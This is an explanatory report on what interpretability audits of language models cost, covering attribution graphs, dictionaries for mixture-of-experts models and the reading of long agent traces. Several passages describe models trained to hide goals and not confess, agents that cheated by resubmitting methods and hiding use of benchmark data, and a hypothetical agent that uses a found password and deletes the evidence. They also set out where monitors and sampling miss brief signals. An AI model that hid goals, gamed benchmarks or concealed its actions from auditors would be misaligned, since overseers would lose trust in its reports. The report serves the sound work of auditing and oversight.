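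Researchers therefore test a graph by changing latents in the original model, and each test takes only about one forward pass. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence a graph assigned to one latent over another and the effect of switching off the first. Agreement was much worse many layers downstream.

### Replacing interventions with regression

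Yin and colleagues' own method, CircuitLasso, runs the model once over a set of prompts and records the activations, with no interventions or backward passes. For each pair of sites, it fits a linear regression that predicts the activations at the later site from those at the earlier one. A penalty (the "lasso") pushes most coefficients to zero, and the rest become the circuit's connections.

On the 17 tasks, CircuitLasso took an average of 16 seconds and got 3.2 connections wrong, while the better gradient method took 49 seconds and got 3.0 wrong. Yin and colleagues then used CircuitLasso to remove gender bias from a classifier that predicts people's professions from Gemma 2 9B's activations. It selected the relevant latents in 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a method based on interventions, and the resulting classifier was about as accurate. The speed-up was somewhat larger than on a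 model with 70 million parameters. But in this test they ranked latents at a single layer and didn't trace a circuit, and the times exclude the manual work of deciding which latents were related to gender. The only full circuit of latents they traced was in GPT-2 small.

The computation needed for CircuitLasso's regression grows with the square of the dictionary's width. For two sites with a million latents each, every pass of the fitting procedure takes about a trillion operations per example, five times as many as running a 100-billion-parameter model on one token. A solver that skipped inactive latents could reduce that number. The regression also finds correlations, which need not be causes. In GPT-2 small, it connected a latent for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often appeared in the same sentences.

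The table compares how each method's cost grows, apart from the growth in the cost of running the model itself.

| Method | More layers | Wider dictionaries | Longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating every pair of latents | Square | Square | In proportion |
| Attribution patching | No extra passes | No extra passes, but possible connections grow with the square | In proportion |
| Attribution graph | In proportion to active latents | Little change if the number of active latents stays the same | Square, or in proportion if tracing stops early |
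| CircuitLasso, neighbouring layers | In proportion | Square | Only the forward pass grows |

Attribution graphs scale best with dictionary width, and an auditor can use them to explain a single suspicious answer. CircuitLasso and attribution patching summarise behaviour over many prompts, so they suit an auditor who already has a collection of examples.

### Hours per prompt

In 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits in a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, and got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

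Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced AI safety researchers $150 an hour in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. At that rate, if each prompt takes three hours whether or not the work succeeds, it costs $450 to study a prompt and $1,800 to get one satisfying account. Studying 10,000 prompts would cost $4.5 million, or 4.5 per cent of a $100 million training run. Computing the 10,000 graphs would take less than 0.01 per cent of the training compute.

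Investigators spend much of their time sorting latents with similar roles into groups by hand, which they must do before they can understand the graph. The grouping is needed because the CLT can split one concept into several narrower latents. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", but no single latent was active on all of them. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a way to automate the grouping by testing how latents respond to prompts that vary one concept at a time. The method worked on two circuits for recalling capital cities in Gemma 2 2B, which are among the easiest circuits to trace.

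Faster grouping wouldn't help with many of the prompts on which the method fails, because the graph often lacks the necessary information. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text but not why the model attended to that part, because the researchers held attention fixed. They could trace attention to pairs of latents, one at each of the two tokens, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents.

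Tracing fails in a different way on unusual prompts. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were errors, meaning computation that the transcoder didn't capture, so the team couldn't trace why the model refused. Auditors are likely to care about such prompts. A larger transcoder trained on more of them might help, but it would take more compute.

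The human hours needed per prompt depend on how many nodes remain after pruning and how familiar the concepts are, so larger models don't necessarily need more. Nobody has published how either changes with model size, so holding the hours constant is an assumption, and probably an optimistic one for models that use concepts people find hard to recognise.

### Investigations by people and by agents

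Whether an investigation finds what is wrong matters more than the time each graph takes. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested this on a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the systems that score AI answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it. The fourth team had no access to the model's weights or training data.

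Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues later trained a CLT with 10 million latents to study the same kind of model. One latent, which represented the scoring flaws, was active in all 100 of their test conversations, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversation format. In one example, suppressing the related latents cut the chance that the model would write a verse exploiting the flaws from about 48 to 12 per cent. This is strong evidence about how the goal worked, but the team already knew what the goal was.

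People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of runs. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many in parallel and having another agent combine their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. At the single-agent rate, four independent runs would include at least one correct answer 43 per cent of the time, so if Anthropic combined ten or more runs, the combining agent often failed to recognise a correct answer when it had one. Anthropic had also developed the agents on this same game, which may have inflated the results.

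Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to confess to it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, the agent wrote up to about 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

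With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool used a second model to write varied fragments of text for the target to continue, and raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the target's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some of the easier targets, where they raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but SAEs added little on any type of target. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the agent's overall success to 22.3 per cent.

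This result is discouraging for interpretability audits, but there are reasons not to generalise it too far. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence that the agent ignored or misread, so a better agent might get more from the same SAEs. In Anthropic's earlier game, interpretability tools were key to success. The hidden behaviours are also artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results vary with how researchers implant a behaviour, and that nobody knows how well those results carry over to behaviours that arise in ordinary training.

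The investigations are cheap. At Haiku 4.5's launch price of $5 per million generated tokens, 25,000 tokens cost about 13 cents. Rereading the conversation at each turn and running the target model add to that, but a run should still cost no more than a few dollars, compared with $450 for three hours of a researcher's time.

### Which labour gets cheaper

The ten guesses would still need checking. At twenty minutes each, this would take a person over three hours, as long as the investigation the guesses were meant to replace. Agents can do much of this checking too, so a person could read the test results instead of running the tests. Anthropic's 2025 work included an agent that builds a test for a specified behaviour, and in 88 per cent of runs its test correctly separated models that had the behaviour from models that didn't.

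This kind of work, where a score shows whether an attempt succeeded, is quickly becoming cheap. Chen and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten well-known failures, including deception and flattery, and had them develop training methods to reduce each. The agents could see their scores on several public benchmarks but not on another that the researchers held back. People had also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five in parallel for that long cost about $130, excluding GPUs, compared with up to $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

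The comparison was uneven because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could try about 150 methods. But auditors testing hypotheses about a circuit would also benefit from being able to try that many methods for the cost of one researcher's day.

Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by luck, and others hid their use of benchmark data. The researchers could catch this because they had chosen the benchmarks, set the rules and had another model read the code, but an audit for unknown dangers has no known correct answers to check results against.

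Models are much weaker at judgement that nobody can score automatically. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had a clear preference. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Choosing between proposals differs from deciding whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is right, but both require judging which evidence would settle a question.

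People aren't reliable at this either. Researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents can make systematic errors on such tasks without trying to deceive anyone, and that human reviewers can miss these errors too, leaving everyone confident in a wrong conclusion. A human check is therefore necessary but can't guarantee much.

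In a rough budget for 10,000 investigations, agents that spend three hours on each at $4 an hour cost $120,000. If a person spends an hour reviewing each result, the reviews cost another $1.5 million, over 90 per cent of the total, and the bill falls from $4.5 million to only $1.6 million. Reviewing one result in twenty would bring it down to about $200,000.

Spot checks work well for common faults. If 2.4 per cent of the investigations involved cheating, a random sample of 500 would include about twelve such cases. But a sample of that size has a 95 per cent chance of missing the one investigation in which an agent dismissed real evidence of sabotage. Developers could have people review the most important results, such as any related to deception, but an agent would usually have to pick those out.

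Repeating an investigation helps only if the failures are independent, and in AuditBench they weren't. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but only about 31 per cent of the time, judging by its overall average, on models that had learned it from examples. When repeated runs find nothing, someone still has to decide whether the model is clean or just hard to audit.

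The cost of this human work should become a smaller part of the audit's overhead as models grow, because it depends on the number of questions and not directly on the number of parameters. If the cost of training rises a hundredfold from $100 million, $1.6 million of human work falls from 1.6 per cent of that cost to 0.016 per cent, unless the auditors have many more questions. But fifty reviewers still need about five weeks to spend an hour on each of 10,000 results, so a developer has to hire more qualified people, accept fewer checks or release the model later.

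## What mixture-of-experts layers change

The dictionary forecasts above apply to dense models, in which every token uses all the parameters. Many of the largest open models now use mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers, which can make an audit much more expensive relative to training.

An MoE layer replaces one large MLP with small ones, called experts. A small network, the router, scores each expert by multiplying the token's activation by a matrix. Only the highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Some models also have a shared expert that runs on every token. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which Shabalin and Piotrowski studied in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), each layer has one shared expert and 256 routed ones, of which eight run for each token.

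Training compute grows with the number of active parameters, but every expert has its own weights, so the amount of knowledge a model can store may grow with the total number of parameters. Figures from AIwire's *China's Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025), OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* and *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers* show a large gap between active and total parameters.

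| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (Alibaba) | 397 billion | 17 billion | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (Alibaba) | 35 billion | 3 billion | 12 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 6 |

### How the overhead ratio could rise twelvefold

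The denominator of the overhead ratio counts only active parameters. If the number of latents per site, n, has to grow with total parameters, the ratio is about (total ÷ active) times that of a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

Training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B takes about the same compute as training a dense model of 3 billion parameters on the same text, but the MoE model would need 35/3, or about 12, times as many latents. Its ratio would therefore be about 12 times higher if the dictionaries for both models used the same amount of text. The factor is about 58 if the text grows as n^0.65, and about 136 if it grows in proportion to n. The MoE model would also need about 12 times as many labels, at the same cost per label, even though it took no more compute to train.

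A developer can also make a model ten times larger by adding experts, without changing the number of active parameters or the training data. If n grows in proportion to total parameters, the overhead ratio rises 45-fold when dictionary text grows as n^0.65, or 100-fold when the text grows in proportion to n. The corresponding increases for a dense model with fixed data were 21-fold and 46-fold.

These factors are better read as upper limits than as forecasts, because the model would have to learn each concept from far fewer examples. The same is true of a dense model enlarged without more training data.

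There is little direct evidence, and it is mixed. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares a dense model and an MoE model with equal active parameters, each with five layers and trained on a billion tokens of code, scientific text and stories. It uses a crosscoder, a dictionary that covers both models. The crosscoder explained about 87 per cent of the variance, and the MoE model had significantly fewer unique features than the dense one. This is the opposite of the assumption behind the multiplier, though an MoE model this small may not have used its extra capacity.

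Shabalin and Piotrowski found weak evidence in the other direction. They took the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. It did for 20.1 per cent of the phrases in Google's MoE model Gemma 4 26B-A4B, but for almost none in dense models. MoE layers have many more neurons, so they may have room for narrower concepts. But the dense models may represent those phrases across several neurons, so the test doesn't measure how many concepts each model represents.

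Alibaba widened its dictionaries by much less than the multiplier. The *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries for its dense models have 16 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. For its two MoE models, the Qwen team also trained a set with 64 times as many, "to capture more fine-grained features". Those dictionaries are four times wider, while the models have 10 and 12 times as many total parameters as active ones.

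Even so, the overhead ratio was higher for the MoE model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, than for the dense Qwen3 8B. An activation in the MoE model has 2,048 numbers, half as many as in the dense model, but a wide dictionary has the same number of weights for either model. The MoE model has a third more layers and about three-eighths of the active parameters. If Alibaba trained both models on 36 trillion tokens, and both sets of dictionaries on 0.5 billion, training one wide set took about 0.012 per cent as much compute as training the model itself for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and about 0.003 per cent for Qwen3 8B. Both shares are tiny, but the MoE model's is about 3.6 times as large.

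### What routing leaves alone

A dictionary on the residual stream works the same way in an MoE model as in a dense one. The router and experts operate inside the layer, and the layer's output is a vector of the usual length, so storage per token doesn't grow with the number of experts. Reading the activations also stays the same small share of training compute.

Attribution graphs also cost about the same relative to training, as long as the number of active latents per token doesn't change. But they may explain less, because if researchers hold the router's choices fixed, as they already do with attention, the graph can't show why the model used the experts it did.

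Running a very large MoE model takes a lot of memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2 takes up a terabyte. This is mainly an engineering problem, and *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes one solution. Goodfire modified software built for serving models to users and collected 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking in one night. Even if each activation came from a different token, the run took less than 0.01 per cent of the compute that Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Earlier experiments used 1,200 to 2,400 tokens per latent. At that ratio, 3 billion activations from one site would be enough for a dictionary with 1 to 2.5 million latents.

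Most published dictionaries for MoE models are for the residual stream, and the largest models have the least coverage. In 2025, Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two SAEs for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1, one trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. Both appear to be for a single layer, judging by the name of the release, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*. Andy Arditi trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents for the much smaller gpt-oss-20b in 2025, and Neuronpedia offers them on its *gpt-oss-20b* page. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer, but its MoE models have only 30 and 35 billion parameters.

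None of these releases came with a compute figure, and it's hard to say how good the dictionaries are. The Qwen team reports that almost none of its latents were dead, so little of the training was wasted, but the latents still may not be the right ones. Explained variance can be misleading too. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the dense model Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the variance. Nearly all of that variance lay along one direction, and the SAEs left 33 per cent of the rest unexplained. They tested only dense models, but an auditor should check for the same effect before trusting high explained variance on an MoE model.

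### Imitating a routed layer

Transcoders are harder because they have to reproduce what the layer computes. In a dense model, that means reproducing one MLP. Each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 257 MLPs with 512 neurons each, or 131,584 neurons in total, and the transcoder also has to reproduce the router's choice of which MLPs to use.

A typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 latents, enough for two per neuron (one for positive activations and one for negative). Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on one layer and counted a neuron as recovered if some latent closely matched both what activated it and what it wrote to the residual stream. The transcoders recovered only 25.6 per cent of the neurons, or 44.0 per cent when the latents were initialised from the neurons' own weights.

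In a similar test on one layer of the dense Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with about 32,000 latents recovered 78 per cent of the neurons, and one with about 256,000 recovered 93 per cent. The smaller transcoder had about three latents per neuron, not far from the two in the MoE test, so width alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The two tests also used different models and sparsity settings. Some of the gap may arise because many MLP neurons in the MoE model rarely run. Neurons that were active more often were more likely to have a latent.

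Matching the dense model's 26 latents per neuron would take 3.4 million latents per layer. Training transcoders of that width at all 40 layers on 8 billion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10²² operations, about 13 times as many as for transcoders of the typical width. That is about 4 per cent of the compute used to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, if Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. This is feasible, but nobody knows whether the wider transcoders would recover the missing neurons. Auditors could also skip the transcoders and study the neurons directly, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues did for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026).

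### One small transcoder per expert

Another option is to train a separate transcoder for each expert. Each one then imitates a simple MLP, but trains only on the tokens the router sends to that expert. In Qwen3-Coder-Next, ten of 512 experts run for each token, so an average expert runs on about one token in fifty. Giving each expert's transcoder 8 billion activations would require about 400 billion tokens of text.

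A single run of the model provides activations for all the experts at every layer, which keeps the compute manageable. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, processing 400 billion tokens takes about 1.3 per cent of the training compute, compared with 0.03 per cent for 8 billion. Storage is more of a problem, because with activations of 2,048 two-byte numbers, the inputs alone would fill 1.6 petabytes per layer. Auditors would probably want to train on the activations as the model produces them.

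Whether each expert needs 8 billion activations depends on how the model divides work among its experts. Suppose a layer has 256 experts, eight of them active for each token, and a single transcoder for the whole layer would need n latents. If each concept belongs to one expert, each expert's transcoder needs only n/256 latents. Every example of a concept reaches the expert that handles it, so the auditors need no extra text. Each token trains only eight of the 256 small transcoders, so training them takes 1/32 of the compute that the single transcoder would need.

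At the other extreme, every expert handles every concept. Each expert's transcoder then needs all n latents and as many activations as the single transcoder had. The auditors must run 32 times as much text through the model, and training takes 256 times as much compute. Training compute differs by a factor of about 8,000 between the two cases, so it depends heavily on how specialised the experts are.

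### How specialised are the experts?

Optimists think routing gives auditors a first decomposition of the model without extra work. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) make the best case for this in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They tested how well a single neuron could detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of code, in 12 models. Neurons in experts did better than neurons in dense MLPs, and the advantage was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts. OLMoE-1B-7B, with about a billion active parameters, beat a dense model from the same family with 7 billion. An earlier paper, *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), had found the same tendency in toy models but left open whether it would hold in large ones.

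The comparison favours MoE models in two ways, though. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any layer and, in MoE models, from any expert. OLMoE has about a thousand experts, which gives it many more chances of a good result. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so its neurons didn't have to distinguish the concept from everything else in the text.

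A language model then labeled whole experts, using the passages on which each expert contributed most to the residual stream. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the names of Iranian provinces and districts. Most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

Experts cost far less to label than latents because there are far fewer of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, while Alibaba's wide dictionaries for it have 6.3 million latents. At the 12.4 cents per label projected for a GPT-5.4 agent, labelling all the experts would cost about $760, compared with about $780,000 for the latents. But the experts' labels, like many latents' labels, could be much too broad and still pass the test, which used only ten passages on which the expert was active and ten on which other experts were.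 The labels also describe only an expert's largest contributions.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain why an expert might do many unrelated things. Because the router only multiplies the activation by a matrix, tokens with similar activations must go to similar experts. But in five models, they found tokens with very different activations that the router also sent to similar experts. Understanding what an expert is for is therefore at least as hard as understanding the activations, which is the problem auditors wanted to use the experts to solve.

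They also ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 different models, through three MoE models to see which experts each solution used. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, which was no more than one model's solutions to two different problems shared. So the experts in use depended at least as much on how a solution was written as on what it was about. This doesn't contradict the finding about LaTeX brackets, since an expert can clearly specialise in the form of a text, but it makes it less likely that an auditor will find all the reasoning about one subject in a few experts.

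Some experts are also used far more than others. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found groups of two to five experts that received up to 70.5 per cent of the router's weight in a layer, across subjects from law to chemistry. The true concentration may be lower, because they measured routing mainly at the last token of multiple-choice questions, which probably plays a similar role whatever the subject. When they suppressed such a group in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, but they didn't systematically compare this with suppressing other experts.

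When routing concentrates on a small group of experts, the other experts produce fewer activations from the same text. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight of its 128 experts for each token, so with even use each expert would run on 6.25 per cent of tokens. If five experts ran on every token, the other 123 would share the remaining three places, and each would run on about 2.4 per cent of tokens on average. Collecting as many activations from each of them as under even use would take about 2.6 times as much text.

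Shared experts also limit what routing can reveal, because they run on every token and so routing doesn't decompose them. Shabalin and Piotrowski computed attribution graphs from the neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B for 23 short prompts. The top two routed experts in a layer had over half of the routed experts' total influence, which would make it easy to decide where to look. But in most layers the shared expert had at least as much influence as all the routed experts together. They caution that this may partly reflect how they built the graphs.

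On this evidence, real models are far from having a separate expert for each concept. Labelling experts is worthwhile because it costs almost nothing, but auditors would still need a dictionary, or some other way to read the activations, to find a concept that is spread over many experts or sits in the shared one. Training the dictionary on the residual stream is safer because the cost then doesn't depend on how work is divided among the experts.

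Auditors who do want to study individual experts have to be careful about which text they use to select those experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the later layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question as to read an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. The layers used different experts once the model began to write its answer to the question. When the researchers removed 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers, the model's error in predicting prompts rose by less than 10 per cent, but its error on the text that followed rose substantially. An auditor who had tested only prompts would have concluded that those experts hardly mattered.

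## Long reasoning traces and agents' records

Auditors pay for dictionaries and simple labels once per model, but they pay to use them on every token they examine. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers a question. Agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and using other tools, can produce many more. They can complete some tasks that would take people weeks, according to the *June 2026 progress report* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models.

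The behaviour that auditors care about may be spread across the record. An agent might find a password early, decide thousands of tokens later to use it, and delete the evidence at the end. An auditor who examined only the final answer would miss all of this.

### Reading one token

To find out which latents are active on a token, auditors need only run the dictionary's encoder, which takes about 2nd operations at one site, against about 2N for the model's own forward pass. For S sites,

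reading cost ÷ inference cost ≈ ndS / N,

where inference means running the trained model. With Gemma 2 9B's figures (n = 131,072 and d = 3,584), reading one site adds about 5 per cent to the cost of inference. Reading all 126 sites takes about 6.4 times as much computation as inference itself. The encoders for all those sites have 59 billion weights, which the hardware also has to hold in memory.

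In a standard transformer with three sites per layer, the fraction is e/4, where e is the expansion factor, so it doesn't depend on the model's size. The same was true of dictionary training. If n has to grow in proportion to N instead, reading every site would take about 30 times as much computation as inference for a model ten times larger than Gemma 2 9B, and about 140 times as much for a model a hundred times larger.

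Reading an MoE model again takes more computation, relative to running it, than reading a dense model does. Alibaba's wide dictionaries for Qwen3-30B-A3B, one per layer, take about four times as much computation per token as the model itself, compared with about 1.2 times for the dense Qwen3 8B and its dictionaries.

Suppose auditors examine X tokens and have to run the model again to get the activations. Then

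overhead ratio ≈ (X / 3D) × (1 + ndS / N).

If the dictionaries widen only with the activations, the model's size cancels again, and what matters is how many tokens the auditors examine compared with how many the model was trained on. (Attention makes the rerun somewhat more expensive on long texts, but the encoders cost the same per token however long the text is.)

Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens. Reading 10,000 of the model's traces, each 20,000 tokens long, at every site would take about 0.006 per cent of the training compute. Reaching 1 per cent would take 1.6 million such traces, and matching the training compute would take about 160 million. An audit before release is unlikely to read that many, but a developer that wanted to read everything a popular model writes could reach that number.

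Storing the activations is more difficult. At two bytes per number, the activations from all 126 sites take up about 0.9 megabytes per token, or 18 gigabytes for a 20,000-token trace whose text fits in about 40 kilobytes. Ten thousand traces would take up 180 terabytes. Auditors would probably run the encoders immediately and store only the active latents.

### What reinforcement learning does to the ratio

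The rule of 6ND operations needs an extra term as developers put a larger share of their compute into reinforcement learning (RL). Writing a practice token takes about 2N operations and learning from it takes another 6N, so if the model writes R tokens and learns from each of them once,

training compute ≈ 6ND + 8NR.

If RL takes as much compute as the rest of training, it doubles the training total and halves the overhead ratio of any given set of dictionaries, though the dictionaries themselves take no less compute. The ratio may fall further when measured in money, because a model writes one token at a time during RL and its chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory, which makes each unit of compute more expensive.

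But RL also gives auditors more to examine. It rewards the model for high scores, so the traces the model writes in practice are an obvious place to look for signs that it is learning to cheat. If RL used as much compute as training on ordinary text, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of that text would write 7.5 trillion tokens in practice, or 375 million traces of 20,000 tokens each. With dictionaries like Gemma 2 9B's, reading all the traces at every site would take about 80 per cent of the total training compute, even if the auditors captured the activations as the model wrote. Reading them at one site would take about 0.6 per cent.

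If RL came to make up almost all of training, those figures would approach 160 per cent and 1.3 per cent. So as RL grows, an audit that reads a fixed sample becomes relatively cheaper, while one that reads a fixed share of the practice traces becomes relatively more expensive.

Auditors would also want to train the dictionaries partly on the traces that RL produces and update them as those traces change, so the cost of the dictionaries would no longer be entirely one-time.

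RL's share may not keep growing at the same pace. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing RL training to improve safety, after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved.

### Reading less

Auditors have several ways to avoid reading every activation. The table is based on Gemma 2 9B's dimensions and the assumption that auditors capture activations while the model runs.

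| What the auditors read | Added computation, as a share of inference |
|---|---|
| All 126 sites, 131,072 latents each | 640% |
| All 126 sites, 16,384 latents each | 80% |
| One site, 131,072 latents | 5% |
| One site, 16,384 latents | 0.6% |
| All sites, 131,072 latents, a random 1% of tokens | 6.4% |
| A simple detector on every token, then all sites on the 0.1% that it flags | 0.6% |

Using a single site is the easiest saving, but a concept may be much clearer at some layers than at others. Narrow dictionaries miss rare concepts. By the rule of thumb from work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with 16,384 latents would have latents only for concepts that appear at least about once in 16,000 tokens of ordinary text, and deception about a test result is probably rarer than that.

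Sampling works well for behaviour that spans many tokens. If a model's plan to cheat takes up 300 tokens of a trace, a random sample of 1 per cent of the trace's tokens has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the plan. If the plan takes up only one sentence of 20 tokens, the chance is 18 per cent. Even if the sample includes a token from the plan, that token may not be one that reveals the cheating.

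A first stage that uses little compute looks like the most efficient option in the table. The simplest detector multiplies an activation by one learned direction and flags the token if the result is high enough. This takes about 2d operations, 131,072 times fewer than running the wide dictionary at the same site. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind list such detectors, called probes, among the tools that interpretability researchers are well placed to build, and describe them as effective monitors that use little compute.

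However, long traces give a detector many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one harmless token in a thousand, it will flag about 20 tokens in every harmless 20,000-token trace. That is manageable if the next stage is a dictionary, but far too many for a person to review. To raise an alarm on only 1 per cent of harmless traces, the detector could wrongly flag just one token in 2 million, assuming its errors are independent. Averaging its scores over a passage should help, but could smooth away a brief signal. Anything the first stage misses also never reaches the expensive second stage.

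### A graph with 60 million nodes

Auditors can learn which latents were active by reading a trace. Finding out how those latents influenced each other takes far more computation, because the size of a complete attribution graph grows with the square of the trace's length.

Take a model with 60 layers and 50 active latents per layer for each token. A 20,000-token trace then has

50 × 60 × 20,000 = 60 million nodes,

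and the square of that is 3.6 × 10¹⁵ possible links. Influence runs only from earlier tokens and layers to later ones, which rules out about three quarters of the pairs, but this still leaves almost 10¹⁵. At two bytes each, they would fill nearly 2 petabytes.

By the earlier formula for complete graphs, aP²/(3D), computing all these links would take up to 4 per cent of the compute used to train a model on 10 trillion tokens, so 25 such graphs could take as much compute as training the model. A complete graph for a 50-token prompt takes 1/160,000 as much. A cross-layer transcoder with about a hundred active latents per token, like the one Ameisen and colleagues used, would reduce the longer graph's compute to about 0.13 per cent of training compute, if it worked on text that long.

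Pruning as severely as Ameisen and colleagues did would leave 6 million nodes and nearly 2 trillion links. Spending one second on each node would take one person about ten months of full-time work.

The computation becomes feasible if auditors trace back from only the most influential latents. Starting from 10,000 of them takes about 0.0007 per cent of the training compute, so 1,500 traces would take about 1 per cent. But the method has to pick the right 10,000, which are only one in 6,000 of the active latents.

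Another problem, which more compute doesn't solve, is that each graph covers a single output token and takes the text before it as given. In a long trace, the model wrote most of that text, so the graph for a final answer may lead back only to the line where the model first wrote the answer. To explain that line, auditors need another graph, and so on. At the three hours and $450 per graph assumed earlier, following a decision through 50 such steps would cost $22,500 for one trace.

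Holding attention fixed also leaves more unexplained in a long trace. Over 20,000 tokens, each attention head could connect about 200 million pairs of tokens, and the auditors may want to know why the model returned to a particular earlier passage.

### Turns and sentences instead of tokens

One way to reduce auditors' work is to analyse units larger than tokens. The best-developed example, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is the turn-averaged SAE (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). It is trained to reconstruct the average of the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn (a single message from the user or the model). If 50 latents are active at a time, auditors have 50 active latents to examine for a 1,000-token turn, instead of the 50,000 activations an ordinary SAE would produce.

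They trained both kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, using a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one test, the model had to name the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, and wrongly answered 95. The most active latents in the ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic. The most active latent in the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

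Der and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the two methods. In one test, the judge had to identify which of ten turns a set of active latents came from. It succeeded 74 per cent of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95 per cent with ordinary ones, which often correspond to specific words in the text and so make a turn easy to recognise. In another test, the judge chose which set of latents better described a whole turn, and it preferred the turn-averaged ones 77 per cent of the time. These are early results on a small model, and the judge was a language model.

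The saving in computation is modest if auditors would otherwise read only one site, since the model still has to process every token and only the encoder runs less often. The larger saving is in interpreting the activations. A 20,000-token trace with 50 active latents per layer produces a million activations at each layer. If auditors gave a language model a ten-token label for each activation across 60 layers, it would have to read 600 million tokens.

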